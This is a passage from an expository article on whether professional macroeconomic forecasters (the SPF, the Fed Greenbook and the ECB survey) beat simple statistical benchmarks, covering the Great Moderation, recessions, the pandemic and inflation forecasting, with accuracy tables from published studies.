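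| MSFE ratio, published to replaced | Bucking, 1 quarter ahead | Bucking, 2 | Bucking, 3 | Overshooting, 1 | Overshooting, 2 | Overshooting, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Consumer spending | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Business investment | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Federal spending | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
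| GDP deflator | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.02 |

Nearly all the gains are in the current quarter. Overshooting still helped in the next quarter for prices and federal spending, but by the third quarter the published forecasts were no better than the altered ones, and for GDP they were slightly worse. The 0.76 for consumer prices is somewhat sensitive to the starting point. It rose to 0.88 when Clements started from the panel's own estimate of the previous quarter's inflation.

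The test understates what forecasters know. It uses their own year-ahead forecast to mark the trend, so the altered forecasts still contain some of their knowledge. It also does not measure how well they judge the speed at which the economy will move along the path, since it changes only the forecasts that leave the path.

### Why the median gained and individuals did not

Individual panelists left the path about as often as the median did, but for most variables this did not make their forecasts more accurate. For current-quarter GDP, the ratio of the MSFE of individuals' published forecasts to that of the altered ones was 1.09 for bucking the trend and 1.04 for overshooting. Three quarters ahead, the ratios were 1.10 and 1.19. Individuals clearly gained only on current-quarter consumer prices, where the ratios were 0.91 and 0.88.

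A few very large errors, perhaps typing mistakes, account for part of the loss. With MAE, which gives such errors less weight, the current-quarter ratios for GDP are both 1.00. But Clements also ran a regression that allowed for shocks common to all panelists, and its results largely agreed with the MSFE ratios. Each percentage point of departure from the path added about 0.3 points to the absolute error of a panelist's GDP forecast for the current quarter, and about 0.75 points three quarters ahead. For current-quarter consumer prices, each point of departure reduced the error by more than half a point.

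As with the model adjustments that van Dijk and Franses studied, errors that hurt each member can cancel in the average. Suppose that the part of a quarter's dip or jump that a well-informed forecaster could foresee has a variance of *S*, and that each panelist foresees it but adds independent noise with a variance of *N*. The extra squared error is then:

- *S* for a forecaster who stays on the path
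- *N* for a panelist who leaves it
- *N*/*K* for the average of *K* such panelists

With *S* = 1, *N* = 2 and *K* = 30, these are 1, 2 and about 0.07. Each panelist would do better to stay on the path, but averaging their departures from it removes almost all of the foreseeable error. A study of individual forecasters can therefore find no skill even when their consensus has some.

In his journal article *Are Professional Macroeconomic Forecasters able to do better than Forecasting Trends?*, Clements (2015) concluded that the consensus could beat the trend to a degree that varied with the variable, but that this ability was "largely limited to forecasts of the current quarter". In the abstract of the working paper, he had credited the survey's superiority to both the panel's changing view of the long run and its departures from the path, with no limit on the horizon. In the article's abstract,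 he dropped the first explanation and confined the second mostly to the current quarter. He also replaced the question of why surveys beat models with the narrower one of whether forecasters can improve on a trend. The 2010 results already fit the narrower conclusion, since the gains from leaving the path had mostly disappeared by the next quarter.

### What half a quarter's data are worth

SPF panelists reply around the middle of the quarter, while Clements's model had data only up to the end of the previous one. To see how much this mattered, he replaced the panel's current-quarter forecasts with those it had made for the same quarter one survey earlier, about six weeks before the model's data ended. The timing now favored the model, and the panel's advantage generally shrank but did not disappear.

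He published no figures for this check, but one can approximate it from his MSFEs by dividing the panel's error two quarters ahead by the model's error one quarter ahead. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.97 for GDP, from 0.74 to 0.97 for consumer spending, and from 0.41 to 0.91 for consumer prices. Almost all of the panel's lead on GDP therefore came from fresher data. The panel kept more of its lead on business investment (0.85), the GDP deflator (0.75) and federal spending (0.56), where it probably had information that the model lacked entirely, such as government budgets.

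McNees noted that looking up this month's interest rate helps in forecasting the quarter's average. Simple arithmetic shows by how much. Assume that the rate follows a random walk from month to month, and that each monthly change has variance *v*. A no-change forecast that carries forward last quarter's average then has an expected squared error of 19*v*/9 for the current quarter. Someone who has seen the first month and simply repeats it has an expected squared error of 5*v*/9. This person has no foresight whatever, yet has an RMSE only 51% as large. Each further quarter ahead adds 3*v* to both errors, so the ratio rises towards 1:

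RMSE ratio *k* quarters after the current one = √[(5 + 27*k*) / (19 + 27*k*)]

The table compares this ratio with the actual ratios of the panel's RMSE to that of a no-change forecast. Stark calculated the actual ratios for bond yields from 1993 to 2007 and for unemployment from 1985 to 2007.

| RMSE ratio to no change, by quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who repeats the first month's figure | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
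| SPF, 10-year Treasury yield | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| SPF, unemployment rate | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For the bond yield, the panel had a large advantage in the current quarter and none a year ahead. In the current quarter it did better than a forecast that repeated the first month's yield, probably because panelists could also see yields in the first half of the second month. At longer horizons it did slightly worse. These results give no sign that the panel could predict bond yields, only that it used yields already published. Similarly, the RMSE of Stark's AR model with monthly data was about equal to the panel's two and three quarters ahead.

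The panel's advantage lasted longer for unemployment than for quarterly growth. A year ahead, the panel was still 23% more accurate than a no-change forecast, far more than knowing one month's data would explain under the random-walk assumption. Its current-quarter RMSE ratio was 0.60 against Stark's ordinary AR model but 0.85 against the one with monthly data, so much of its lead there came from the extra data. But the ratio then stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 at all the longer horizons, and all of these leads were statistically significant. One reason may be that unemployment tends to keep rising or falling for several quarters, so forecasters who can tell which way it is moving benefit for longer. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* continues these comparisons with the same benchmark models.

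### The Fed staff's reading of the present

Federal Reserve staff put more work into measuring the current quarter than any private forecaster is likely to. They imitate the methods of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, so they can often estimate a figure closely before the agency releases it. They also adjust for temporary events such as dock strikes and hurricanes. In 2002 Christopher Sims suggested that the Greenbook's good record might come from this effort.

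Faust and Wright (2009), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, tested whether the staff's advantage came only from a better estimate of the current quarter. The staff had saved the data it had at the time of each forecast, and Faust and Wright recovered 145 of these files, from March 1980 to December 2000. They first ran a set of statistical models on the data up to the previous quarter, then ran them again with the staff's forecast for the current quarter added as if it were an official figure. If the staff's only advantage was its estimate of the current quarter, the models should forecast as well as the staff in the second run.

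The table gives the RMSE ratio of the Greenbook to the simplest of the successful models, an AR with four past quarters.

| RMSE ratio of Greenbook to AR model, by quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, model uses data to last quarter | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Output growth, model also has the staff's current quarter | – | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
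| GDP deflator, model uses data to last quarter | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GDP deflator, model also has the staff's current quarter | – | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GDP deflator, model has the staff's first four quarters | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For output growth, the staff's RMSE in the current quarter was 2.17 percentage points, against 2.77 for the AR model. One quarter ahead, both had an RMSE of 2.75, even though the model did not use the staff's estimate of the current quarter. The difference between them was not statistically significant at any later horizon. Faust and Wright also tried models that used dozens of other economic series, and none clearly beat the AR model. Their results for the period since 1984 were similar.

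The staff kept their lead on inflation. Even a model given the staff's forecasts for the current quarter and the next three made larger errors than the staff in later quarters. Faust and Wright had expected statistical models to overtake the staff after a quarter or two on both variables, but the staff's lead lasted longer than that for inflation and ended sooner for the other variable. They left open whether the staff had more information about inflation or made better use of it.

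The staff's growth forecasts still had some value beyond the current quarter. When Faust and Wright averaged the Greenbook with forecasts from one of the larger statistical models, the best weight on each was about one-half, and the combination was modestly more accurate than either alone. The two therefore contained partly different information. The Greenbook's assumed path for interest rates, which the staff do not necessarily expect, may also have raised or lowered its measured accuracy.

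The SPF figures show how much a good first quarter can improve a cumulative score like McNees's. If errors in different quarters were uncorrelated, the error variance for growth over four quarters would be proportional to the sum of the four quarterly MSFEs. In Clements's figures, that sum is 1.09 for the panel and 1.28 for the model, which gives an RMSE ratio of 0.92, even though the panel's lead in the fourth quarter alone was negligible.

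### Which movements forecasters capture

Nibbering, Paap and van der Wel (2015), in *What Do Professional Forecasters Actually Predict?*, approached the same survey without starting from a benchmark. They split five US series into a trend, a business cycle of movements lasting between six quarters and eight years, and an irregular part containing everything shorter. They then estimated how strongly the panel's mean forecast reflected each part:

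forecast = β₀ + β₁ × trend + β₂ × cycle + β₃ × irregular + error

A perfect forecast would have β₀ = 0 and the other three weights equal to 1. The data run from the first survey in 1968 to the middle of 2014, but the split removed three years at each end. They split the data using both a filter that separates slow from fast movements and a statistical model of the three parts, to check that the results did not depend on the method.

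| Weights in current-quarter forecasts | Trend | Cycle | Irregular, filter | Irregular, statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| GDP price index | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.13 | −0.80 |
| Unemployment | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Housing starts | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.24 | −0.38 |

With both methods, the weights on trend and cycle were close to 1, but those on the irregular part were far lower. The largest irregular weight, 0.58, was for unemployment, which panelists could already partly observe. At longer horizons, the forecasts captured the cycle less well. Nibbering and colleagues suggest that panelists mostly reproduce the latest published values and do not anticipate the next irregular movement.

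The weights of nearly 1 are less impressive than they look. Nibbering and colleagues worked with levels, and last quarter's level of GDP already contains almost all of this quarter's trend and most of its cycle. Anyone who extrapolated from it would get similar weights. The results hardly changed when they replaced the panel's forecasts with those of simple time-series models. The panel had a slightly lower RMSE than a model with a trend and a cycle, but the difference was significant in only one part of the sample.

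These findings are compatible with the seemingly conflicting result of Clements, who found that the panel gained by departing from the path to the trend in the current quarter, if panelists notice the start of a lasting dip in growth in the early data but cannot predict a one-quarter blip. The two studies divide the data differently. Nibbering and colleagues count a two-year dip as part of the cycle, and a forecaster who saw it coming would have departed from the path to the trend in Clements's test.

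The SPF also asks panelists for the probabilities that inflation and output growth will fall within different ranges. *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?* (Clements 2018) compared these probability forecasts with simple ones that assume future uncertainty will equal its past average. The panel's combined forecasts were no better than the simple ones, although panelists can widen their ranges in a crisis and narrow them in calm times. This was true even at the shortest horizons, where that flexibility should help most because panelists know most about the near future. Most individual panelists also failed to beat the simple forecasts on inflation.

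A reader can therefore estimate the uncertainty around a forecast about as well from past errors as from the panel's own probabilities. Stark calculates ranges from past errors. The panel's RMSE for growth in the current quarter is 1.84 points, measured against output figures from five quarters after their first release. The range that should contain growth 80% of the time is therefore 4.7 points wide, so the panel's forecasts leave a great deal of uncertainty even at the horizon where its advantage is largest.

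### One to five years ahead in the euro area

The European Central Bank's survey collects forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth one, two and five years ahead, a longer range than the US survey's. Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, tested whether the panel's mean forecast beat a no-change rule and two versions of an AR model. Like Stark, he gave the benchmarks only the data that panelists had. The survey counts its horizons from the latest available figure. In January, the latest GDP figure is for the third quarter of the previous year, so the one-year-ahead growth forecast is for the third quarter of the current year.

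In the 35 surveys from 2002 to the third quarter of 2010, Profumo found no strong evidence that the panel beat the benchmarks at any of the three horizons. The result hardly changed when he used later revisions of the data or other ways of penalizing errors. The no-change forecast of unemployment five years ahead had significantly smaller squared errors than the panel's. The panel did better in the 20 surveys from 2008 to 2012, most clearly against the no-change rule for inflation two years ahead, but it still lost on unemployment five years ahead.

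The record is too short to settle much about long horizons. The 35 surveys cover less than nine years, so almost all of the five-year forecasts overlap, and they amount to fewer than two separate tests. Profumo used versions of the Diebold–Mariano test that allow for small samples, which reduces false findings but also makes a real advantage harder to detect. His failure to find one is weaker evidence against an advantage than a near tie in a long sample would be. An earlier evaluation by Bowles and colleagues, covering 1999 to 2008, found the panel moderately better than simple benchmarks on growth and unemployment, but it did not correct for sample size.

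Profumo points out that the US panel's advantage had largely disappeared by about his shortest horizon. That fits the evidence on output growth, where Stark found almost no advantage beyond the next quarter, but not on unemployment, where the US panel still beat its benchmarks by a wide margin a year ahead. The difference may come from the financial crisis, which fell in the middle of the euro-area sample but after Stark's ended, or from the smaller number of surveys.

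## Does the answer depend on the years studied?

The size of a forecaster's errors can change from one decade to the next, and so can the forecaster's lead over a benchmark. When the economy becomes calmer, nearly everyone's errors shrink, but a benchmark's may shrink more than a forecaster's, so a forecaster can become more accurate and still lose some of that lead.

Suppose quarterly growth is the sum of a fixed average, a part that a good forecaster can predict, and a part that nobody can. A benchmark that always predicts the average misses the other two parts. The forecaster misses only the unpredictable part but adds some noise by misreading the evidence. If these components are uncorrelated, the variance of each forecast's error is the sum of the variances of the components in that error.

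| | Turbulent years | Calm years |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the foreseeable part | 9 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the unforeseeable part | 7 | 3.75 |
| Variance of the forecaster's noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benchmark's RMSE | √16 = 4.00 | √4 = 2.00 |
| Forecaster's RMSE | √7.5 = 2.74 | √4.25 = 2.06 |
| RMSE ratio | 0.68 | 1.03 |

In the calm years, the forecaster's RMSE falls by a quarter, but they go from beating the benchmark by a wide margin to doing slightly worse than it. They still predict everything foreseeable and add no more noise than before, but there is little to foresee in those years.

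### The Great Moderation

US output and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s and stayed so until about 2007, a period economists call the Great Moderation. *Forecast Errors Before and After the Great Moderation* (Gamber, Smith and Weiss, 2008) reports that the standard deviation of annualized output growth fell from nearly 5 percentage points in 1947–1983 to 2.2 points in 1984–2008, while that of inflation fell from 3.3 points to 1.05.

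D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, compared the Greenbook and the SPF median with a naive forecast before and after the start of 1985. For output, the naive forecast was average growth over the previous ten years. For inflation, it was the average change in inflation over those years, which is close to a forecast of no change. They calculated both from data available at the time. Like McNees's, the forecasts cover cumulative spans, in this case one to four quarters starting with the current one.

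| MSFE ratio to the naive forecast, by quarters covered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output growth** | | | | |
| Greenbook, 1975–84 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Greenbook, 1985–99 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| SPF, 1975–84 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SPF, 1985–99 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| **Change in inflation** | | | | |
| Greenbook, 1975–84 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
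| Greenbook, 1985–99 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| SPF, 1975–84 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPF, 1985–99 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.82 |

The panel's year-ahead inflation forecasts follow the same pattern as the invented example. They became more accurate, with their RMSE falling from about 1.35 points to 0.84 (calculated by multiplying the ratios by the naive forecast's MSFEs and taking square roots). But the naive forecast's RMSE fell further, from 2.39 points to 0.62, so the panel went from much more accurate than the naive forecast to much less accurate.

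The evidence that forecasters' lead shrank after the mid-1980s is much stronger than the evidence that it disappeared. D'Agostino and colleagues concluded that no forecast since then had been better than tossing a coin beyond the first quarter, but that is too strong for output. The panel's MSFE ratio of 0.74 for growth over a year means that its RMSE was still 14% lower than the naive forecast's. The difference was not statistically significant, but 15 years contain only 15 separate one-year spans, so a real lead of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

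The split also shows that the ratio for a long sample can mislead, because it mostly reflects the most turbulent years. For 1975 to 1999, the panel's ratio for growth over a year was 0.51, close to the early figure of 0.46, although 60 of the 100 quarters came after 1984. The naive forecast's MSFE was 13.18 in the early period and 2.03 in the later one. The first 40 quarters therefore account for 81% of the benchmark's total squared error, which gives the early ratio 81% of the weight in the overall ratio.

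Statistical models also became less accurate relative to the naive forecast. D'Agostino and colleagues tested a factor model that drew on 131 monthly series. Its MSFE ratio to the naive forecast for industrial production a year ahead rose from 0.43 in 1971–84 to 1.22 in 1985–2002. For unemployment, it rose from 0.56 to 0.90. A simple AR model of industrial production had ratios of 0.95 and 0.98, so it barely beat the naive forecast in either period. The factor model's early advantage came from the other variables, which later became less useful. Models could still predict employment much better than the naive forecast, however.

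### The same years with a time-series benchmark

In *Macroeconomic Volatility, Predictability and Uncertainty in the Great Moderation*, Campbell (2004) compared the SPF median with an AR(1) model of output growth from 1969 to 2003, placing a break in the third quarter of 1984.

| RMSE ratio of the SPF to the AR(1) model | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over a quarter | 0.87 | 1.04 |
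| Growth over a year, all surveys | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| Growth over a year, fourth-quarter surveys only | 0.72 | 1.17 |

The panel's errors for quarterly growth fell by about 46%, from an RMSE of 3.98 points to 2.13, while the model's fell by 55%. Campbell also found that the share of the variation in quarterly growth explained by the panel's forecasts fell from 30% to −4%. A negative share means the period's average growth rate would have been a better forecast.

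Campbell estimated his AR(1) benchmark once, on revised data for the whole period, so its forecasts for the 1970s already reflected the growth of the 1990s. Stark, who gave his AR model only real-time data, still found that the panel had a lead in current-quarter forecasts after 1985. Campbell's ratios above 1 therefore probably exaggerate how badly the panel did after the break. But his benchmark had the advantage of hindsight in both periods, so this does not easily explain why the ratio rose.

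Gamber and colleagues used a fairer benchmark for this purpose, an ARMA model, a simple member of the ARIMA family. They chose and estimated a new version for every month from late 1968 to 2002, using the data of the day. Dividing the MAEs they report gives these ratios:

| MAE ratio to the ARMA model | SPF, before 1984 | SPF, from 1984 | Greenbook, before 1984 | Greenbook, from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
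| Growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Growth, 4 quarters ahead | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters ahead | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Forecasters lost most of their lead on growth, but their lead on inflation hardly changed. D'Agostino and colleagues found that forecasters did lose their lead on inflation, because the benchmark was a naive rule close to a no-change forecast. After 1984, that rule also became more accurate than ordinary time-series models. In the same study, the mean squared error of an autoregressive model's year-ahead forecasts of consumer price inflation rose from 0.87 to 1.22 times that of the naive rule. Forecasters also fell behind the naive rule but stayed ahead of the time-series models.

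Gamber and colleagues also tested whether the change in relative accuracy was larger than chance would produce. They divided each forecast error by the average size of the ARMA model's errors in neighboring months. The scaled errors did not change significantly at any horizon for either variable. Forecasters may have lost their lead on growth, but the data are also consistent with a constant lead.

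### The Greenbook over longer spans

Greenbook forecasts extend further ahead than the SPF's. Tulip (2005), in *Has Output Become More Predictable?*, measured how much the staff's output forecast errors shrank after the start of 1984 and compared this with the fall in the variance of growth. The next table compares one period with another, so its numbers are not error ratios.

| After 1984 divided by before, by quarters covered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
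|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbook MSFE | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3.19 |
| Variance of output growth | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

For spans of up to a year, the staff's MSFE fell by about three-fifths and the variance of growth fell by about four-fifths, so the ratio of MSFE to variance roughly doubled. The variance is the MSFE of a benchmark that always forecasts the period's average growth. The staff's forecasts became more accurate, but their lead over this benchmark shrank a great deal.

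The apparent tripling of errors over eight quarters means little, since Tulip had only four such forecasts from before 1984. The forecasts from 1992 to 2001 are more worrying, because growth over two years tended to be low when the staff predicted high growth, and high when they predicted low growth. They missed the boom of the late 1990s and then the downturn. Tulip compared their forecasts with a benchmark that projected average growth since 1947, using only data available at the time. From the early 1990s, the benchmark beat the staff's two-year forecasts.

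That decade contains only about five separate two-year spans, and Tulip acknowledged that the staff may have been unlucky. Over 1980 to 2001, the staff's MSFE for two-year growth was 7.9 against a variance of 9.7, a ratio of 0.81. In the published version, *Has the Economy Become More Predictable?* (2009), Tulip concluded that inflation and output had become more predictable, though the results for output were mixed, while the part of their fluctuations that the staff could predict had virtually disappeared.

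Chang and Hanson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee*, extended the Greenbook's record to 2008. They compared the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of ten variables from 1997 onwards with a random walk, an AR(1) and an average of several simple time-series models. The staff were significantly more accurate at horizons of less than a quarter. A year ahead, at least one of the three benchmarks was typically as accurate as the staff. Comparing the staff with the best of the three is somewhat harsh, because nobody could have known in 1997 which would be best for each variable. The staff did relatively well on consumer spending and unemployment, and poorly on inventories, government spending and inflation.

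### Why the lead shrank

Economists still disagree about what caused the Great Moderation. Gamber and colleagues cite an estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson that better policy accounted for 20% to 30% of the moderation in output, and smaller shocks for the rest. In *Uncertainty and the Economy* (2024), Bekaert, Engstrom and Ermolov attribute the Great Moderation to smaller supply shocks and calmer ordinary demand shocks.

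Smaller shocks alone would not have erased forecasters' lead. An AR(1) can explain a share φ² of the variance of growth one quarter ahead, whatever the size of the shocks. If every shock were half as large, all the errors would halve and the ratios between them would stay the same. Campbell tested whether the panel's errors and the AR(1)'s had shrunk in the same proportion. He could reject this at the 3% level for quarterly growth and the 6% level for annual growth, so something else probably changed as well.

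D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that inflation may have become harder to predict because it became less persistent. If a rise in inflation used to last for years and now fades within a few quarters, today's figures contain less information about next year's.

Monetary policy may also have changed the relationships that forecasters relied on. Before 1985, the best predictors of output a year ahead were gaps between longer-term interest rates and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve controls. When the Fed raised its rate far above long-term yields to fight inflation, a slump often followed. When D'Agostino and colleagues removed the eight interest-rate gaps from their 131 series and re-ran the factor model for 1971–84, its MSFE ratio for industrial production a year ahead rose from 0.43 to 0.66. After 1985, most of the gaps lost their predictive power for output.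 Tulip similarly speculates that changes in monetary policy drove many of the earlier fluctuations and had fairly predictable effects.

A central bank that acts on good forecasts can also hide how good they were. If its staff foresee a slump and it cuts interest rates early enough to prevent one, growth turns out to be average, and a benchmark that always predicts average growth scores well. Private forecasters who expect the cut will predict average growth too, so they can at best match the benchmark.

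The reversal in the BVAR's performance during the 1980s suggests that changing relationships hurt mechanical forecasts too. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, note that many studies attribute the instability of small VARs to changes in monetary policy. They tested 86 ways of dealing with it in real time. Averaging several models and pulling coefficients towards prior values were consistently among the best. Estimating a model only on the latest 60 quarters was among the worst, probably because the smaller sample made the estimates less precise.

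Short samples remain a serious alternative explanation. In May 1974, the Fed's staff predicted growth of 1.8% over the four quarters to early 1975, but output fell by 6.1%. Tulip found that the mean squared forecast error for growth over a year was 0.37 of its earlier level after 1984, but 0.61 if the four quarters around that episode are left out. One recession therefore accounts for much of the apparent improvement in accuracy.

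### Recessions

The United States had four recessions between 1969 and 1982 but only two between 1984 and 2006. Fildes and Stekler found that forecasters had generally not predicted US recessions before they began, and had failed to recognize the downturns of 1974 and 1981 even as they happened. The forecasts showed the economy slowing, but forecasters sometimes realized that a slowdown had become a recession only after the quarter in which output peaked. They also overestimated growth in slowdowns and recessions, and underestimated it in recoveries and booms.

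Forecasters rarely predicted recessions that did not come. The main exception was in 1978–79, when Fildes and Stekler suggest that forecasters were overcompensating for having missed the recession that followed the 1973 oil shock. Forecasters were also willing to predict the end of a recession, sometimes too early. The limited British evidence is similar. Terence Mills and Gordon Pepper found that forecasters failed to predict the turning points of the 1979–82 and 1989–92 recessions, and often could not identify a peak or trough when it occurred.

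Stekler's explanation was that forecasters began with no expectation of a recession, so bad news could not persuade them that one was coming. He and a co-author later suggested that forecasters may also find a false alarm more costly than a missed recession. But even a forecaster without these biases would seldom publish a negative number. Suppose that growth next year will be 2.5% without a recession and −2% with one, and that the chance of a recession is 30%. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

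0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.15%

This forecaster predicts a slowdown, as the panel often did. The forecast turns negative only when the chance of a recession exceeds 56%, and the chance is rarely that high before a recession has started.

The simple benchmarks are worse at turning points. A historical average never predicts a recession. A same-change rule predicts one only after output has fallen, and keeps predicting it until output rises. An AR(1) with mean growth of 2.5% and φ of 0.4 predicts a fall next quarter only if output has just fallen at an annual rate of more than 3.75%. It predicts a fall two quarters ahead only if output has just fallen at an annual rate of more than 13%.

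Forecasters can miss a recession and still beat a benchmark during it. The staff's May 1974 forecast of 1.8% growth was 7.9 points too high, but a rule that predicted 3% growth would have been 9.1 points too high. Campbell found that in 1980 the panel's forecast captured nearly all of the fall in output, while the AR(1) still predicted slight growth. Much of the forecasters' large lead before 1985 probably came from recessions like these. Financial indicators were harder to beat than the simple rules, at least while the gap between long and short interest rates still predicted output.

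### Output and unemployment since 2008

The 2008–09 recession followed the same pattern. The consensus forecasts that Franses cites for US growth in 2009 were 4.5 points too high in June 2008 and 2.2 points too high that November. A constant forecast of 2.5% would have been 5.3 points too high. The consensus did not predict the recession in June, but it still beat a simple average, and by November its error was less than half the average's.

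In the slow recovery afterwards, forecasts of growth again tended to be too high. *GDP Forecasts Have Consistently Been Too High* (2015), a commentary from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, gives an example. In December 2014 the median Fed policymaker expected growth of 2.8% in 2015, and the Congressional Budget Office expected 2.9%. A year later, growth looked likely to be about 2.2%. The average growth rate of the previous few years would have been a closer forecast than either, but the average since 1947 would have been further off.

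The pandemic made forecast errors much larger in 2020. According to official estimates at the time, US output fell at annual rates of 5% in the first quarter and 31% in the second, then rose at a rate of 33% in the third. The table shows three benchmarks applied one quarter at a time, using the same AR(1) as above.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −31 | 33 | |
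| Same change | −5 | −31 | 48.8 |
| AR(1) | −0.5 | −10.9 | 37.8 |
| Historical average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 |

An error of 30 points adds as much to a sum of squared errors as 225 quarters, or about 56 years, of ordinary 2-point errors. Any RMSE ratio that includes 2020 therefore depends mostly on two or three quarters. For forecasts made a year earlier, the ratio will be close to 1 because everyone missed by about the same amount. For forecasts of the current quarter, it will heavily favor professionals. By mid-May 2020, they could see that businesses had closed and that unemployment had risen from 3.5% in February to 14.7% in April. A forecaster who then predicted a fall of only 20% would have had an error about a third as large as the AR(1)'s.

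False alarms had been rare, but in late 2022 many forecasters expected a US recession in 2023, and output grew by more than 2% that year. Predicting average growth would have been more accurate, although a single year is little evidence about the general record. The next section covers a separate failure, the forecasts of the 2021 to 2023 inflation surge. Researchers now also compare methods separately for the periods before and after the pandemic, as a 2026 study of machine-learning forecasts does.

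The choice of years affects users of forecasts as well as researchers. Since November 2007, according to Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), Fed policymakers have regularly published their views on whether the uncertainty around their own forecasts is higher or lower than the past average. Their answer depends on which years they include in that average. In Gamber and colleagues' figures, the SPF's average error for growth four quarters ahead was 3.6 points before 1984 and 1.7 points afterwards, so an outlook that looks unusually uncertain compared with the later period could look unusually certain compared with the earlier one.

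## Are professional forecasters better at predicting inflation?

US output growth has fluctuated around a fairly stable average, but average inflation has drifted. Consumer price inflation was low before 1969, peaked at about 14% in the following 15 years, and averaged 2.3% from 1996 to 2002. This drift causes errors in any model whose forecasts return to a past average. If inflation averaged 6% for 15 years and the central bank then brought it down to 2% and kept it there, an AR(1) with φ of 0.5, estimated on the latest 60 quarters, would still predict inflation of 5.5% a year ahead after the first year at 2%. It would predict 4.5% after five years and 3.25% after ten, because the high-inflation quarters leave the estimation window slowly. In practice, the estimate of φ would also rise, since a lasting drop looks like persistence, and this would reduce the error somewhat.

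A no-change rule adjusts as soon as inflation reaches its new level. A forecaster can adjust earlier by noticing that the central bank has changed its policy and judging, perhaps wrongly, that the change will work.

### The one-year no-change rule

Many economists hoped to do better by using unemployment. A Phillips curve, named after the economist A. W. Phillips, links low unemployment to rising wages and prices. In its modern form, inflation rises when unemployment is below a "natural" rate and falls when it is above:

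inflation over the next year − inflation over the last year = −β × (unemployment − natural rate)

If β is zero, the equation predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last year. Comparing a Phillips curve with that no-change rule therefore tests whether unemployment helps predict inflation.

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, ran this test on about 15 years of forecasts. None of the Phillips-curve forecasts was more accurate than the rule, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip. Clement (2001) gives more detail in *The Magic's Gone*. From 1984 to 1999, the rule was 88% more accurate than a textbook Phillips curve, which presumably means that the curve's error was 1.88 times as large. The rule was also at least 4% more accurate than a model built on an index of 85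 economic indicators, and about as accurate as one that used past values of unemployment and inflation.

The textbook version failed because the relationship had weakened. In data for 1960 to 1983, unemployment of 4% implied that inflation would rise by about one percentage point over the following year, but in data for 1984 to 1999 it implied a rise of only a quarter of a point. Anyone who relied on the older relationship would have kept predicting higher inflation as unemployment fell during the 1990s. A San Francisco Fed (2002) letter lists possible reasons for the instability, including changes in monetary policy that alter what people expect, shifts in the labor force, and changes in productivity.

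The Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts provide a direct test of professionals. From 1984 to 1996, the staff's forecast error was 1.01 times the rule's. The staff used Phillips curves among many other inputs, so this near-tie is evidence against their whole forecasting process, including their judgment. However, the sample covers only about 13 separate one-year spans, all from a period of steady inflation, and the Fed's success in keeping inflation steady may have made the rule look more accurate than it otherwise would.

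### Surveys against models

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, compared a wider set of methods, including time-series models, ten Phillips-curve regressions and 15 models that used bond yields. They re-estimated each model every quarter and predicted inflation over the next four quarters, up to the end of 2002. They also scored forecasts from the SPF, the twice-yearly Livingston survey of economists and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers.

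The benchmark was an ARMA(1,1) model, which predicts inflation from its last value and the last forecast error. The table gives each method's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. The core consumer price index (CPI) excludes food and energy, and the PCE deflator is a price index for household spending that the Fed uses in its policy work.

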